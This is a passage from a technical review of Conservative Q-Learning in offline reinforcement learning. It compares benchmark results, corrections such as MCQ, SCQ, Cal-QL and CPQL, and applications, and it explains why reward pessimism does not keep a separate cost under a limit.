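The return fell by about 45% on two datasets and hardly at all on the third. A larger underestimate did not mean a larger loss, because a critic whose values are far too low overall can still rank the actions correctly. On the medium-expert data, Equation 1 underestimated by 151 and the policy lost almost none of its return, but on the mixed data it underestimated by only 23 and the policy lost nearly half.

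The losses may occur because a hopper episode ends when the robot falls, and Equation 1 favours actions that end the task sooner. The medium-expert result shows that this is not always harmful.

The second comparison is between automatic tuning of $\alpha$, with a budget of $\tau=10$, and a fixed $\alpha$ of 5. The maze figures are the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Task and data | Automatic tuning | Fixed $\alpha=5$ |
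|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, "diverse" | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Large maze, "play" | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Large maze, "diverse" | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Hopper, medium | 1,866 | 1,583 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 3,628 | 3,589 |
| Walker, random-expert | 4,183 | 3,935 |

The researchers tried three budgets, but the table shows only one fixed weight $\alpha$. A different fixed $\alpha$ might have narrowed the gap, so the comparison does not show that $\alpha$ has to change during training.

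The published tables give different CQL returns for the hopper's mixed data, 1,563.2 in the first ablation and 1,866.1 in the tuning comparison. The second number is also the figure for the medium data, and the first is probably right. D4RL scores are a linear rescaling of returns, and the hopper's medium and medium-expert results determine the scale. On that scale, CQL's published score of 48.6 on the mixed data corresponds to a return of about 1,550. If the first number is right, automatic tuning would have raised the return from 1,003 to 1,563, which is still the largest relative gain among the walking robots.

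A third comparison was between the two versions of the log-sum-exp penalty, CQL($\mathcal{H}$) and CQL($\rho$). On medium-expert data from a simulated running robot, CQL($\mathcal{H}$) had a return of 7,235 and CQL($\rho$) had 3,996. On the hopper's medium data, CQL($\mathcal{H}$) had 1,866 and CQL($\rho$) had 1,166. CQL($\rho$) did better on the hand's pen task with human data, scoring 55.8 against 37.5 for CQL($\mathcal{H}$). The choice between the two versions can therefore matter as much as the choice between CQL and another method.

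### CQL's standing since then

The scores from 2020 are a poor guide to current rankings because Kumar and colleagues used the first release of D4RL, whose dataset names end in "v0". D4RL's maintainers later replaced the walking-robot datasets, and most recent papers use "v2", in which the old "mixed" data are called "medium-replay". Scores on the two versions are not comparable, even for the same robot.

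Newer methods use CQL as a baseline or a component. *Peng's Q(λ)* names six successors designed to make CQL less pessimistic. The paper also reports that its multi-step method consistently and significantly outperforms existing one-step methods on D4RL, but this claim comes from the method's developers, who had good reason to tune it well.

The same paper describes CQL's performance as highly sensitive to $\alpha$ and cites three earlier studies in support. The maze results above also support this, since changing how $\alpha$ was set more than doubled the success rate. Published comparisons are therefore harder to interpret, because a poorly chosen $\alpha$ can make CQL look worse than it is.

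### CQL as a component

In *Few is More*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the penalty to train teams of agents in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents learn general skills, such as retreating and attacking, from recordings of a few small battles, then fight battles of other sizes. The method, SD-CQL, did best on 10 of 14 sets of tasks, by up to 65%, and came within 4% of the best rival on the other four.

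These gains cannot be attributed to the CQL term alone. SD-CQL also learns to predict what each agent will observe next, and it adds an imitation loss because errors in the value estimates grow with the number of agents. Wang and colleagues note that a policy that is more conservative on the recorded tasks usually carries over less well to new ones.

The penalty is also used to train language models. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) introduced implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. ILQL builds on implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value of the better recorded actions without ever querying the value of an unrecorded one. ILQL adds CQL's log-sum-exp penalty to the loss. To write text, it shifts the token probabilities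 of a model trained by imitation towards tokens with higher learned values.

CQL's penalty fits language models well. The vocabulary is finite, so the program can compute the log-sum-exp exactly, and the penalty has the same form as the usual next-token prediction loss.

### Two applications with measured results

In a mobile-network study, Alizadeh and colleagues showed how misleading records can affect CQL. They simulated 21 cells and collected data from four controllers: one chose at random, one always raised the handover offset, one always lowered it, and one followed a rule-based method like those already in use. Each run had 17 decisions, and the reward was higher when fewer handovers went wrong.

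Trained on all the data, CQL scored 20.69, 10.3% below the rule-based method's 23.08. The researchers attributed the shortfall to runs that had no failures only because each simulation covered 300 seconds. After they removed these runs by hand, CQL scored 23.13, 0.2% above the rule-based method. CQL's penalty could not have solved this problem because it does not correct lucky rewards for recorded actions.

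When phones moved at speeds absent from the training data, the filtered version beat the rule-based method by 4% at one traffic load and 7% at another. (The 7% is CQL's gain according to the averages in the paper's table, although the text attributes it to a rival method.) These gains are uncertain because they amount to 1.7 and 3.4 points, while the standard deviations of CQL's scores were 11.5 and 15.8. All the tests took place in a simulator.

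Sharifullin, Gorshkov and Clay (2026), in *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization*, applied CQL to prior authorization, the approval that health insurers in the United States require before some medical procedures. The decision depends on long policy documents. At each of up to 20 steps, the program either reads one more passage or stops and decides. The reward is 1 for a correct decision, −1 for a wrong one, and −0.1 for each passage read. The requests were synthetic, and a fixed set of rules determined the correct answers.

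| Method | Correct decisions | Average steps | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 92% | 20.0 | −1.06 |
| Imitation | 92% | 20.0 | −1.06 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 92% | 10.6 | −0.12 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 62.5% | 3.4 | +0.01 |
| Always read five passages | 62% | 6.0 | −0.26 |

Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on pairs of better and worse recorded choices, without a critic. CQL was 30 percentage points more accurate than the best fixed rule, but it achieved this by never stopping early. On the reward it was trained on, CQL scored −1.06, slightly worse than the −1 that a program would have earned by stopping at once and always deciding wrongly.

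The data contain 8,352 actions across 2,000 episodes. Each episode has one stop, so stopping makes up about 24% of all actions, well above an equal share among the 11 available actions. Sharifullin and colleagues nevertheless argue that the penalty suppressed stopping because each episode contains only one stop and several reading steps.

The strength of the penalty may explain more of CQL's behavior. Rewards in this task are at most 1, and $\alpha$ was also 1, so the loss weighted the recorded action frequencies heavily relative to the rewards. The state contains an average of the passages read so far but not the number of passages. If the top-ranked passage was the most common next choice in most such states, a program that copied the most common choice would keep reading until it reached the limit. Imitation and CQL both did this, although the recorded episodes lasted only three to eight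 steps.

Results with a higher cost per passage support this account. When the cost was 0.2 and CQL was trained on new data that included it, CQL stopped after 14.9 steps on average and still decided 91.5% of requests correctly. The difference in reward between reading and stopping had become large enough to partly overcome CQL's bias towards the recorded choices.

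## When the penalty lowers values too far, and how it has been corrected

On the prior-authorization task, CQL ended up copying the records, an extreme case of a common fault in which the penalty also lowers values that were already correct. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows how large this effect can be. The researchers collected 200,000 transitions from a mediocre controller for a simulated two-legged robot. The controller scored 20 on the D4RL scale, and its average Q-value was about 193. CQL with $\alpha=5$ learned a much better policy from these data, scoring 45.9, but its critic's average Q-value was only 76.

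The penalty can lower values too far for several reasons. As the three-dose example showed, it lowers the values of good actions that are merely rare in the data. It also doesn't account for how close an action is to the recorded ones, so only the network's generalisation can keep the value of an unrecorded dose between two recorded doses from falling too far.

### Rare actions and uncertain actions

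The correction $-\alpha(\mu/\beta-1)$ depends on an action's share of the records, not on how uncertain its value is. Suppose the high dose's recovery scores vary between patients with a standard deviation of 5. If 10 of 100 patients got the dose, the standard error of its average is about 1.6. If 1,000 of 10,000 did, it is 0.16. With $\mu=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$, CQL lowers the value by 4 in both cases.

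The penalty raises values too far in a state with a single record. The recorded dose then has $\beta=1$, so the correction is $+\alpha(1-\mu)$, which raises the value of a dose that one patient happened to recover on.

Methods that penalise uncertainty directly have improved since Levine and colleagues assessed them in 2020, though unevenly. *Peng's Q(λ)* lists scores for 15 walking-robot datasets, which average 82.9 for EDAC, which trains a varied ensemble of critics, 67.3 for CQL, and 50.4 for UWAC, which estimates uncertainty without an ensemble. EDAC trained for three million steps, three times as long as the others. So uncertainty can be a better basis for pessimism than an action's frequency in the data, if it is estimated well.

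The four corrections below do not count records either. They change which values the penalty lowers, or how far.

### Constructed targets for unseen actions

Mildly Conservative Q-learning (MCQ), which Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed, gives unrecorded actions a training target of their own. In its exact form, an action with $\beta(a\mid s)=0$ gets the value

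$$\max_{a':\,\beta(a'\mid s)>0}Q(s,a')-\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small positive number. In the first dose example, four units would get a value just under 10. That is still almost 30 too high, but it does no harm, because two units keeps the highest value and the target for day two is the correct 9.

With continuous actions, a program cannot list everything that $\beta$ might do. MCQ therefore trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model that proposes actions resembling the recorded ones in a given state. It draws $N=10$ proposals and uses the highest Q-value among them as the constructed target $y'$. The critic then minimises

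$$w\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right]+(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[(Q(s,a)-y')^2\right].$$

The second term applies to every action the policy proposes, because MCQ has no reliable test for whether an action is in the data. The term therefore also affects the values of recorded actions, but only weakly if $w$ is close to 1. For the three doses in a table, with $w=0.95$ and proposals that follow $\beta$ exactly, the values settle as follows.

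| Dose | Target | CQL (Equation 2, $\alpha=1$) | MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5.67 | 5.03 |
| Middle | 4 | 4.00 | 4.14 |
| High | 8 | 4.00 | 7.75 |

If the high dose is really worth 8, MCQ keeps a treatment that CQL would discard. But if the dose is worth only 3 and the estimate of 8 came from a few lucky recoveries, MCQ corrects almost none of the error. MCQ would do better if the error came from overestimating an action in the next state that is missing from the data, because it limits the value of that action.

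Lyu and colleagues prove that the exact version performs at least as well as the behaviour policy, leaving sampling error aside. For the practical version they prove that $y'$ exceeds the best recorded action's value by at most

$$\left(1-(1-2\epsilon)^N\right)\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ bounds the total variation distance between the fitted model and $\beta$. They summarise this as "no erroneous overestimation will occur", which is too strong. With $\epsilon=0.01$, ten proposals, $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards up to 1, the bound allows an excess of 18 on a scale that ends at 100.

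On the 15 walking-robot datasets, MCQ averaged 79.2 over four training runs and CQL averaged 67.3. Most of the gain came on poor data. On the three datasets of random actions, MCQ averaged 25.8 and CQL 10.2. On the expert datasets, the only clear gain was for the hopper, where CQL's runs varied widely. On the running robot's random data, plain SAC, which has no penalty, scored 29.7, slightly above MCQ and far above CQL's 17.5. Random actions cover the possibilities well, so a penalty had little to correct.

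Mild pessimism sometimes does worse, though. In the four medium and large mazes, the scores listed in *Peng's Q(λ)* average 25.0 for MCQ and 36.4 for CQL. MCQ also needs the fitted model of behaviour that CQL was designed to avoid, and each training step takes about 35% longer. The weight $w$ needs tuning for each task. Lyu and colleagues recommend setting it to at least 0.7, and the Q-values collapsed at 0.5.

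### Penalising only distant actions

*Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* addresses the problem of distance. Its method, SCQ, relies on the earlier point that networks estimate values more reliably near recorded actions than far beyond them. It counts an action as out-of-dataset only if it lies at least a distance $\delta$ from the nearest action recorded in that state, and minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi_{\text{far}}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim D}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right].$$

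Here $\pi_{\text{far}}$ is the current policy restricted to those distant actions. With recorded doses of one and two units and a threshold of one unit, the penalty would apply to a dose of four units but not to one of 1.5 units. SCQ has no term that raises the values of recorded actions, because it never penalises them directly.

This makes a difference only if the policy proposes some actions near the data. In the straight-line example, the policy put all its weight on four units. SCQ's objective then gives $6+4\alpha$ for one unit, $10-6\alpha$ for two and $18-26\alpha$ for four. These are CQL's values with $\alpha$ subtracted from each, so the ranking is the same and two units still never comes out best.

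Distance is also an imperfect measure of whether a network can fill in a value. If doctors gave only one or five units, SCQ with the same threshold would penalise three units, even though that dose lies between them. If the recorded doses were one and two units, it would not penalise 2.9 units, even though that dose is above both and its value could be badly wrong.

Searching the whole dataset for the nearest action is impractical, so the algorithm passes each proposed action through a conditional variational autoencoder and measures how much the output differs from the input. An action counts as distant if this difference is above the dataset average. Using the average as the threshold avoids another setting to tune, but some recorded actions will also count as distant.

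The bound on every Q-value mentioned earlier allows the learned value to exceed the true one by up to $\varepsilon$, but it assumes that the critic is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ for every action close to the data, which is most of what one would want to prove. According to a second theorem, for any penalty weight in CQL there is some weight for SCQ that gives a value between CQL's and the true one. This can hold only where CQL's value is already a lower bound, and the theorem gives no method for finding the SCQ weight.

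The paper reports that SCQ outperformed state-of-the-art methods on D4RL, and that layer normalisation did not provide the same benefit. SCQ addresses the problem of distance most clearly, but like MCQ it depends on how well a generative model fits the data.

### A floor for later online training

Values that are all far too low may do no harm while the program learns only from the dataset, but they become a problem if it then continues learning online. In *Cal-QL*, Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) tested CQL on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up and place an object using camera images. CQL reached a return of about 0.5 from the dataset, but its performance dropped soon after online training began, then recovered while the Q-values rose to their true range.

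They explain the drop by a mismatch between old and new value estimates. Trying an action online shows its real value. If the critic has undervalued the good actions from the dataset, even a poor new action can look better than all of them, and the policy switches to it. The program then needs more trials to recover its initial performance.

Cal-QL, short for calibrated Q-learning, stops lowering a value once it falls below that of a reference policy. The reference is normally the behaviour policy, with value $V^\beta(s)$. The penalty becomes

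$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\left[\max\left(Q(s,a),V^\beta(s)\right)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right).$$

If $Q(s,a)$ is below $V^\beta(s)$, the maximum equals $V^\beta(s)$, a constant, so the first term does not lower $Q(s,a)$ further. The second term still raises the values of recorded actions. Nakamoto and colleagues call a critic calibrated if, in every recorded state, its average value over the policy's actions is at least $V^\beta(s)$.

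Consider one update in the three-dose example, where the doctors' true average is 4.5. Suppose the critic's values for the low, middle and high doses have sunk to 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5. The policy gives the doses 20%, 30% and 50% of the time and the doctors gave them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. With $\alpha=1$ and a step size of 0.5, the penalty alone changes the values like this:

| Dose | Before | After CQL's update | After Cal-QL's update |
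|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.30 |
| Middle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| High | 1.50 | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| Policy's average | 1.45 | 1.39 | 1.58 |

CQL's update lowers the policy's average estimate even though it is already about 3 below what the doctors achieved, while Cal-QL's update raises it. Suppose the program then goes online and tries a new dose that is worth 3.5. The dose looks excellent next to estimates around 2, so the policy adopts it. If the policy's average estimate had reached 4.5, the dose would correctly look worse than what the policy already does.

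The floor can leave bad actions with values that are too high. If the high dose has a correct target of 3, Cal-QL with $\alpha=1$ gives it a value of 4, because nothing offsets the upward push below the floor. CQL would give −1. Cal-QL can therefore rank actions incorrectly below the floor, and the effect grows with $\alpha$.

Cal-QL is a one-line change to CQL and adds no new settings. The program can estimate $V^\beta(s)$ by adding up the rewards that followed each recorded state, so the floor does not depend on estimates for unseen actions. This requires complete episodes, and if a state appears only once, its floor comes from a single outcome and may reflect luck. Nakamoto and colleagues report that Cal-QL outperformed the best existing methods on 9 of 11 tasks that combine offline and online training. These results are evidence about later learning, but provide little evidence of how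 good the policy is before it goes online.

### Multi-step targets

Conservative Peng's Q(λ) (CPQL), from *Peng's Q(λ)*, keeps CQL's log-sum-exp penalty and changes the Bellman target. Besides the critic's estimate for the policy's next action, the target uses what happened next in the records. For consecutive recorded steps, the target is

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\left[(1-\lambda)\,Q(s_{t+1},a')+\lambda\,y_{t+1}\right],\qquad a'\sim\pi,$$

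where $\lambda$, at least 0 and below 1, sets the weight on the recorded continuation. The program works backwards through segments of five steps. Peng and Williams introduced this kind of target for online learning in 1994.

A multi-step target reduces overestimation before the penalty has any effect. In the first dose example, the critic overestimated the value of four units on day three as 18. For a patient who got two units that day and scored 10, the ordinary target for day two was 16.2, while the correct value is 9. The multi-step target is $0.9\times(0.5\times18+0.5\times10)=12.6$ with $\lambda=0.5$, and 9.72 with $\lambda=0.9$.

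It also introduces its own error. Suppose the critic correctly valued two units at 10, but the patient got one unit and scored 6. With $\lambda=0.5$, the target for day two is 7.2 instead of 9, because half of it reflects a choice the policy would not make. For a fixed policy, repeated updates converge to the Q-values of a mixture that follows $\beta$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi$ otherwise.

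#### What the theorems add

The penalty's correction averages to zero under $\beta$, so only the policy's share of the mixture contributes, and the mixture's value falls by $\alpha(1-\lambda)D_{\text{CQL}}$ in each state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=1$, if a policy departs from the data in every state as much as the three-dose policy does, the total reduction is 187 under CQL and 56 under CPQL with $\lambda=0.7$.

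Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.3 in CQL would have the same effect on the total, so this is not an advantage in itself. The $\alpha$ required for the lower bound in the paper's Theorem 1 has $1-\lambda$ in its denominator, so the threshold is more than three times as high with $\lambda=0.7$ as with $\lambda=0$. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why CPQL works with a small $\alpha$ in practice. A more likely reason is that CPQL's targets depend less on estimates for unseen actions, which leaves less error for the penalty to offset.

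Theorem 2 compares the learned mixture with the behaviour policy. Without sampling error, it states that

$$J(\lambda\beta+(1-\lambda)\hat\pi)\ge J(\beta)+\frac{\alpha(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_s\left[D_{\text{CQL}}(\hat\pi,\beta)(s)\right],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the best learned mixture value and the average is over the states that the mixture visits. The paper's appendix notes that with $\lambda=0$ the result coincides with CQL's Theorem 3.6, so this guarantee is less new than the paper claims. For the three-dose policy, going from $\lambda=0$ to 0.7 cuts the guaranteed gain by 70% and the sampling error that counts against it by only about 18%. The theorem also concerns the mixture, while the algorithm trains an actor and never mixes it with $\beta$.

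Theorem 3 bounds how far the mixture falls short of the best policy. One part of the bound grows with $\lambda$ and with the distance between $\beta$ and the best policy, and the other shrinks as $\lambda$ rises. This suggests using a large $\lambda$ when the recorded behaviour is good. But the bound is too loose to be of much use. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between $-1$ and $1$, $\lambda=0.5$ and a total variation distance of 0.1, the first part alone is 1,000, while returns cannot differ by more than 200.

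#### Scores on 29 datasets

The main benchmark covers 29 D4RL datasets. CPQL trained for a million steps on each, with five random seeds. Averaging the published scores within each group gives:

| Tasks | Datasets | CQL | MCQ | Best other method | CPQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robots | 15 | 67.3 | 79.2 | 79.6 (EPQ) | 83.5 |
| 24-joint hand | 8 | 11.7 | 15.5 | 21.1 (CSVE) | 20.8 |
| Mazes | 6 | 50.6 | 46.4 | 63.0 (implicit Q-learning) | 66.3 |

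EPQ and CSVE also modify CQL. EPQ concentrates the penalty on states whose records cover too few actions, and CSVE learns conservative values for states instead of actions. CPQL had the highest score or came within 2% of it on 22 datasets. Nearly all of its gain on the hand tasks came from the two pen datasets. In one of the simplest mazes, it scored 68.6, compared with 84.0 for CQL. A later comparison in the paper includes QDQ, a 2024 method that penalises uncertainty. On the nine datasets with scores for both, QDQ averages 94.2 and CPQL 92.9.

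The comparison with CQL is not entirely even, because the researchers searched over seven values of $\alpha$ and eight of $\lambda$ for each dataset, while most of the CQL scores come from earlier papers. Kumar and colleagues published the CQL scores for the hand and the mazes in 2020. On four datasets the selected value of $\lambda$ was 0, which switches off the multi-step targets and leaves CQL's own objective with a tuned $\alpha$.

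| Dataset | Published CQL | CPQL with $\lambda=0$ | Chosen $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot, medium | 47.0 | 66.6 | 0.1 |
| Hopper, random | 7.9 | 31.5 | 0.1 |
| Running robot, expert | 96.3 | 98.0 | 3 |
| Large maze, "diverse" | 14.9 | 46.6 | 5 |

The average gain is 19 points on these four datasets and 14 across all 29. So a good part of CPQL's lead over the published CQL scores must come from tuning and from differences in the code and networks.

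The experiment with the mediocre controller isolates the effect of multi-step targets better, because both methods used $\alpha=5$. CQL scored 45.9, while CPQL scored 63.5 with $\lambda=0.3$ and 81.3 with $\lambda=0.7$. The average Q-value rose from 76 to 130 and then 174, still below the controller's 193. This shows that multi-step targets help when $\alpha$ is too high, or at least higher than CPQL's search often selected, but not how they compare with CQL at its best $\alpha$.

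#### Going online

CPQL's smaller underestimate should also help when training continues online, and the paper tests this over 300,000 online steps. For the walking robots, online training drops the penalty for both methods, using SAC after CQL and the multi-step method alone after CPQL.

| Method | Walking robots, 9 datasets | Mazes, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 85 | 87 |
| Cal-QL | 66 | 84 |
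| RLPD | 96 | 96 |
| CPQL | 106 | 91 |

RLPD trains online from the start and draws part of each batch from the recorded data. Its lead in the mazes suggests that offline pretraining is not always worthwhile if online trials are available.

Cal-QL's poor result on the walking robots does not necessarily contradict Nakamoto and colleagues, who tested it on different tasks. The new curves support their diagnosis: after offline training with CQL, a larger $\alpha$ caused a deeper drop in performance at the start of online training, and Cal-QL avoided the drop. Cal-QL then improved slowly, possibly because it kept applying a penalty online. If so, a fairer comparison would switch the penalty off for Cal-QL too.

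### The case for keeping the simple penalty

Each correction adds something that can fail or needs choosing.

| Method | Extra model | Extra settings | Extra demands on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCQ | Generative model of actions | $w$ and $N$, in place of $\alpha$ | None |
| SCQ | Generative model of actions | Distance threshold, set automatically | None |
| Cal-QL | None | None | Complete episodes |
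| CPQL | None | $\lambda$ and segment length | Consecutive transitions |

CPQL adds only about 4% to the running time, so its main drawback is the need to choose $\lambda$. The theory implies that $\lambda$ should match the quality of the data, but this did not predict the best settings very well. The best value found in the search was 0.9 for the two-legged walker's random data and 0 for the running robot's expert data. The paper attributes the second value to the expert's low score of about 85. Someone with a simulator can try all 56 combinations, but a hospital cannot, so a method with one setting has a real advantage there over a method with two.

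A smaller $\alpha$ may also achieve much of what the corrections do. With $\lambda=0$ and $\alpha=0.1$, CPQL's code scored 66.6 on the running robot's medium data and 31.5 on the hopper's random data, compared with 64.3 and 31.8 for MCQ. These are only two results, selected from many settings, but CPQL's code needed neither a generative model nor constructed targets to reach them.

CQL's wide margin can also be an advantage. MCQ places unseen actions just below the best recorded one, so a small error in the network can rank one of them highest. CQL usually pushes them further down, which does little harm if none of them is any good. CQL's poor scores on random data and its better scores than MCQ in the large mazes are consistent with this explanation, although the mazes differ from the walking tasks in many other ways.

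Whether excessive pessimism is the main limit on offline learning probably depends on the task. In the experiment with the mediocre controller, the score rose as the underestimate shrank. But on the walker's medium data, removing the penalty altogether made the policy fail. *Peng's Q(λ)* reports scores of 85.1 and 79.4 for CPQL at two values of $\lambda$, and −0.2 at both values for the same multi-step method without the penalty. With the larger $\lambda$, the average Q-value without the penalty fell from about $4\times10^{11}$ to 476, but the policy still failed.

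CPQL's best settings in the mazes also used a fairly strong penalty. The selected $\alpha$ was between 5 and 10, with a penalty budget of 0.8, and $\lambda$ was at most 0.3 in five of the six mazes. The critics had five hidden layers in the mazes, compared with three in the other tasks. CPQL's improvement over CQL in the mazes may therefore come more from the deeper critics than from a weaker penalty.

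## Why pessimism about reward does not keep cost under a limit

CQL and its corrections are pessimistic only about reward, but many tasks also limit a second quantity. A hospital may want the best recovery scores but require average side effects to stay below some level, and a chemical plant may want the highest yield from a reactor that must not overheat.

### A separate cost with its own limit

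The standard model for such tasks is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost $c$ to every transition, so each line of the records becomes $(s,a,r,c,s')$. Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected discounted sum of rewards under a policy, and $J_c(\pi)$ the expected discounted sum of costs. The problem is

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le\kappa,$$

where the cost limit $\kappa$ is a number that someone sets in advance. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) gives the usual offline version, which adds a second condition, $D(\pi\,\|\,\beta)\le\epsilon$, to keep the policy close to the data. A policy can meet either condition and break the other.

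The cost limit applies to an average, and CQL doesn't ensure that even the average stays within it. With $\kappa=2$, a policy may cause a cost of 8 in one episode if enough other episodes have low costs. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, call meeting a limit on average statistical safety and consider it too weak for most engineering systems, which must respect their limits at every step.

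### Costs do not enter the objective

CQL's loss contains the recorded states and actions, the Q-values, the penalty weight $\alpha$ and the Bellman targets, which include rewards. Neither the cost $c$ nor its limit $\kappa$ appears in the loss, and the dataset that Kumar and colleagues define does not record cost.

Suppose two hospitals have identical records of states, treatments, recovery scores and next states, but treatment A has severe side effects in the first hospital and none in the second. If CQL starts from the same random seed, it makes the same updates on both datasets and learns the same policy. If A gives the best recovery scores and the side-effect limit rules out using it often in the first hospital, this policy either breaks the limit there or gives up recovery unnecessarily in the second.

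No choice of $\alpha$ ensures that CQL keeps cost under a limit, and neither do the corrections to CQL, because they all use only states, actions, rewards and next states. The theorems don't limit cost either, since the lower bounds concern $J_r$ and "safe policy improvement" means a limited loss of reward. This argument fails only if the states or rewards carry some information about cost.

### Two treatments, one of them over the limit

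A one-step example shows how large the violation can be. Treatment A has a reward of 10 and a cost of 8, and treatment B has a reward of 6 and a cost of 1. The doctors gave each treatment to half their patients, and the cost limit $\kappa$ is 2.

If the policy gives A with probability $p$, its expected reward is $6+4p$ and its chi-squared divergence from the data is $(2p-1)^2$. By Theorem 3.5, CQL's best policy maximises

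$$6+4p-\alpha(2p-1)^2,$$

and for $\alpha\ge1$ the maximum is at $p=\tfrac12+\tfrac{1}{2\alpha}$. The expected cost is $1+7p$.

| Policy | Share of A | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL, $\alpha=1$ | 100% | 10 | 8 |
| CQL, $\alpha=2$ | 75% | 9 | 6.25 |
| CQL, $\alpha$ without limit | 50% | 8 | 4.5 |
| Best policy within the limit | 14.3% | 6.57 | 2 |

The limit allows A for at most one patient in seven, but CQL always gives it to at least half. The actor in the training loop treats the current Q-values as fixed, and its policy is twice as far from an even split as the theorem's policy, so at $\alpha=2$ it still gives everyone A.

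More pessimism does lower the cost here, but only towards the doctors' own average of 4.5. In a one-step problem the divergence $D$ limits how far the two can differ:

$$\left|J_c(\pi)-J_c(\beta)\right|\le\sigma_c\sqrt{D},$$

where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the recorded costs, 3.5 in this example. At $\alpha=2$, $D$ is 0.25, so the policy's cost can differ from 4.5 by at most 1.75, and it does differ by exactly that much.

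This bound would be useful if the doctors had been well within the limit. With $\kappa=5$, any $\alpha$ of at least 7 would keep the theorem's policy under the limit. But calculating that threshold requires the costs, which CQL does not use.

### Recorded does not mean safe

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) prove a similar bound for longer tasks in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*. If a policy stays close to the behaviour policy, its cost exceeds the behaviour policy's cost by at most a term that grows with the distance between them. They take this to guarantee that the learned policy is at least as safe as the recorded behaviour, but the bound allows its cost to be higher. With $\gamma=0.99$, costs of at most 1 per step and a KL divergence of 0.005, the term is about 1,000, even without the part that depends on the cost critic, while no policy in that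 problem can have a discounted cost above 100.

Even matching the data exactly would not keep cost under the limit if the recorded behaviour exceeds it. Guo and colleagues trained a policy to imitate all the data for each of four simulated robots. On a scale where anything above 1 breaks the limit, the policies' costs were 4.36, 5.38, 12.14 and 19.04. A very large $\alpha$ makes CQL copy its data too, so its costs on these datasets would probably be similar.

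Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that real records often contain mostly safe behaviour, with some unsafe attempts to gain more. They took half of their own test data from a safe controller with low rewards and half from an unsafe one with high rewards. A policy that matches such data may break the cost limit because the data contain unsafe actions.

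Deleting the unsafe episodes before training can remedy this, but it can also sacrifice reward that the cost limit permits. In the one-step example, deletion leaves only B, for a reward of 6 instead of the permitted 6.57. Xu and colleagues argue that over a longer task, it also removes high-reward transitions that a policy could have combined with safe ones.

Deleting unsafe episodes may not even keep the policy safe. Suppose treatment lasts two days, a patient gets A or B each day, and the chart on day two looks the same whichever was given on day one. Every recorded patient got A on one day and B on the other, so every episode has a reward of 16 and a cost of 9. If the cost limit is 10, no episode is unsafe and there is nothing to delete. A makes up half the records on each day, so the theorem's policy at $\alpha=1$ gives A on both days. Without discounting, its total reward is 20 and its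 total cost is 16, which is over the limit.

CQL succeeded in the mazes by joining parts of different episodes. When total cost is limited, it can also join the high-cost parts of episodes that each stayed within the limit, and the combined episode can exceed it.

### Pessimism about cost has the opposite sign

Applying the same penalty to a second critic trained on cost would make its estimates optimistic, because the penalty lowers the estimates for unseen actions. A conservative cost critic has to err towards overestimating the cost of those actions.

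Evidence from learners that can still try actions suggests that underestimating costs leads to violations in practice. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies this underestimation as a key reason why such learners break limits during training. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) attribute violations to errors in estimated cumulative cost and to exploration that ignores cost. An offline learner can't discover these errors by trying actions, so guarding against them is more important.

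The two critics also need different kinds of accuracy. Guo and colleagues note that a reward critic can be wrong without harm as long as it ranks the actions correctly, whereas a cost critic that underestimates cost may lead to an unsafe policy. In the two-treatment example, suppose both cost estimates are too low by 1, so A appears to cost 7 and B appears to cost 0. The order of the estimates and the gap between them are still correct, but a policy that gives A to two patients in seven now appears to meet the limit of 2 when its real cost is 3.

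CQL's log-sum-exp term makes the problem worse because it lowers the highest estimates most. In a reward critic, those are the estimates most likely to be too high, but in a cost critic they belong to the actions that look most dangerous. With $\alpha=1$ and correct targets, applying the penalty unchanged to a cost critic lowers A's estimated cost from 8 to 7.0 and raises B's from 1 to 2.0.

#### How an unseen action becomes attractive

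Many methods for constrained problems rank actions by a combined score, $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$, where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ come from the reward and cost critics and $\lambda$ sets how much cost counts against reward. If the penalty lowers both estimates for an unseen action by $x$, the score becomes

$$(Q_r-x)-\lambda(Q_c-x)=Q_r-\lambda Q_c+(\lambda-1)x.$$

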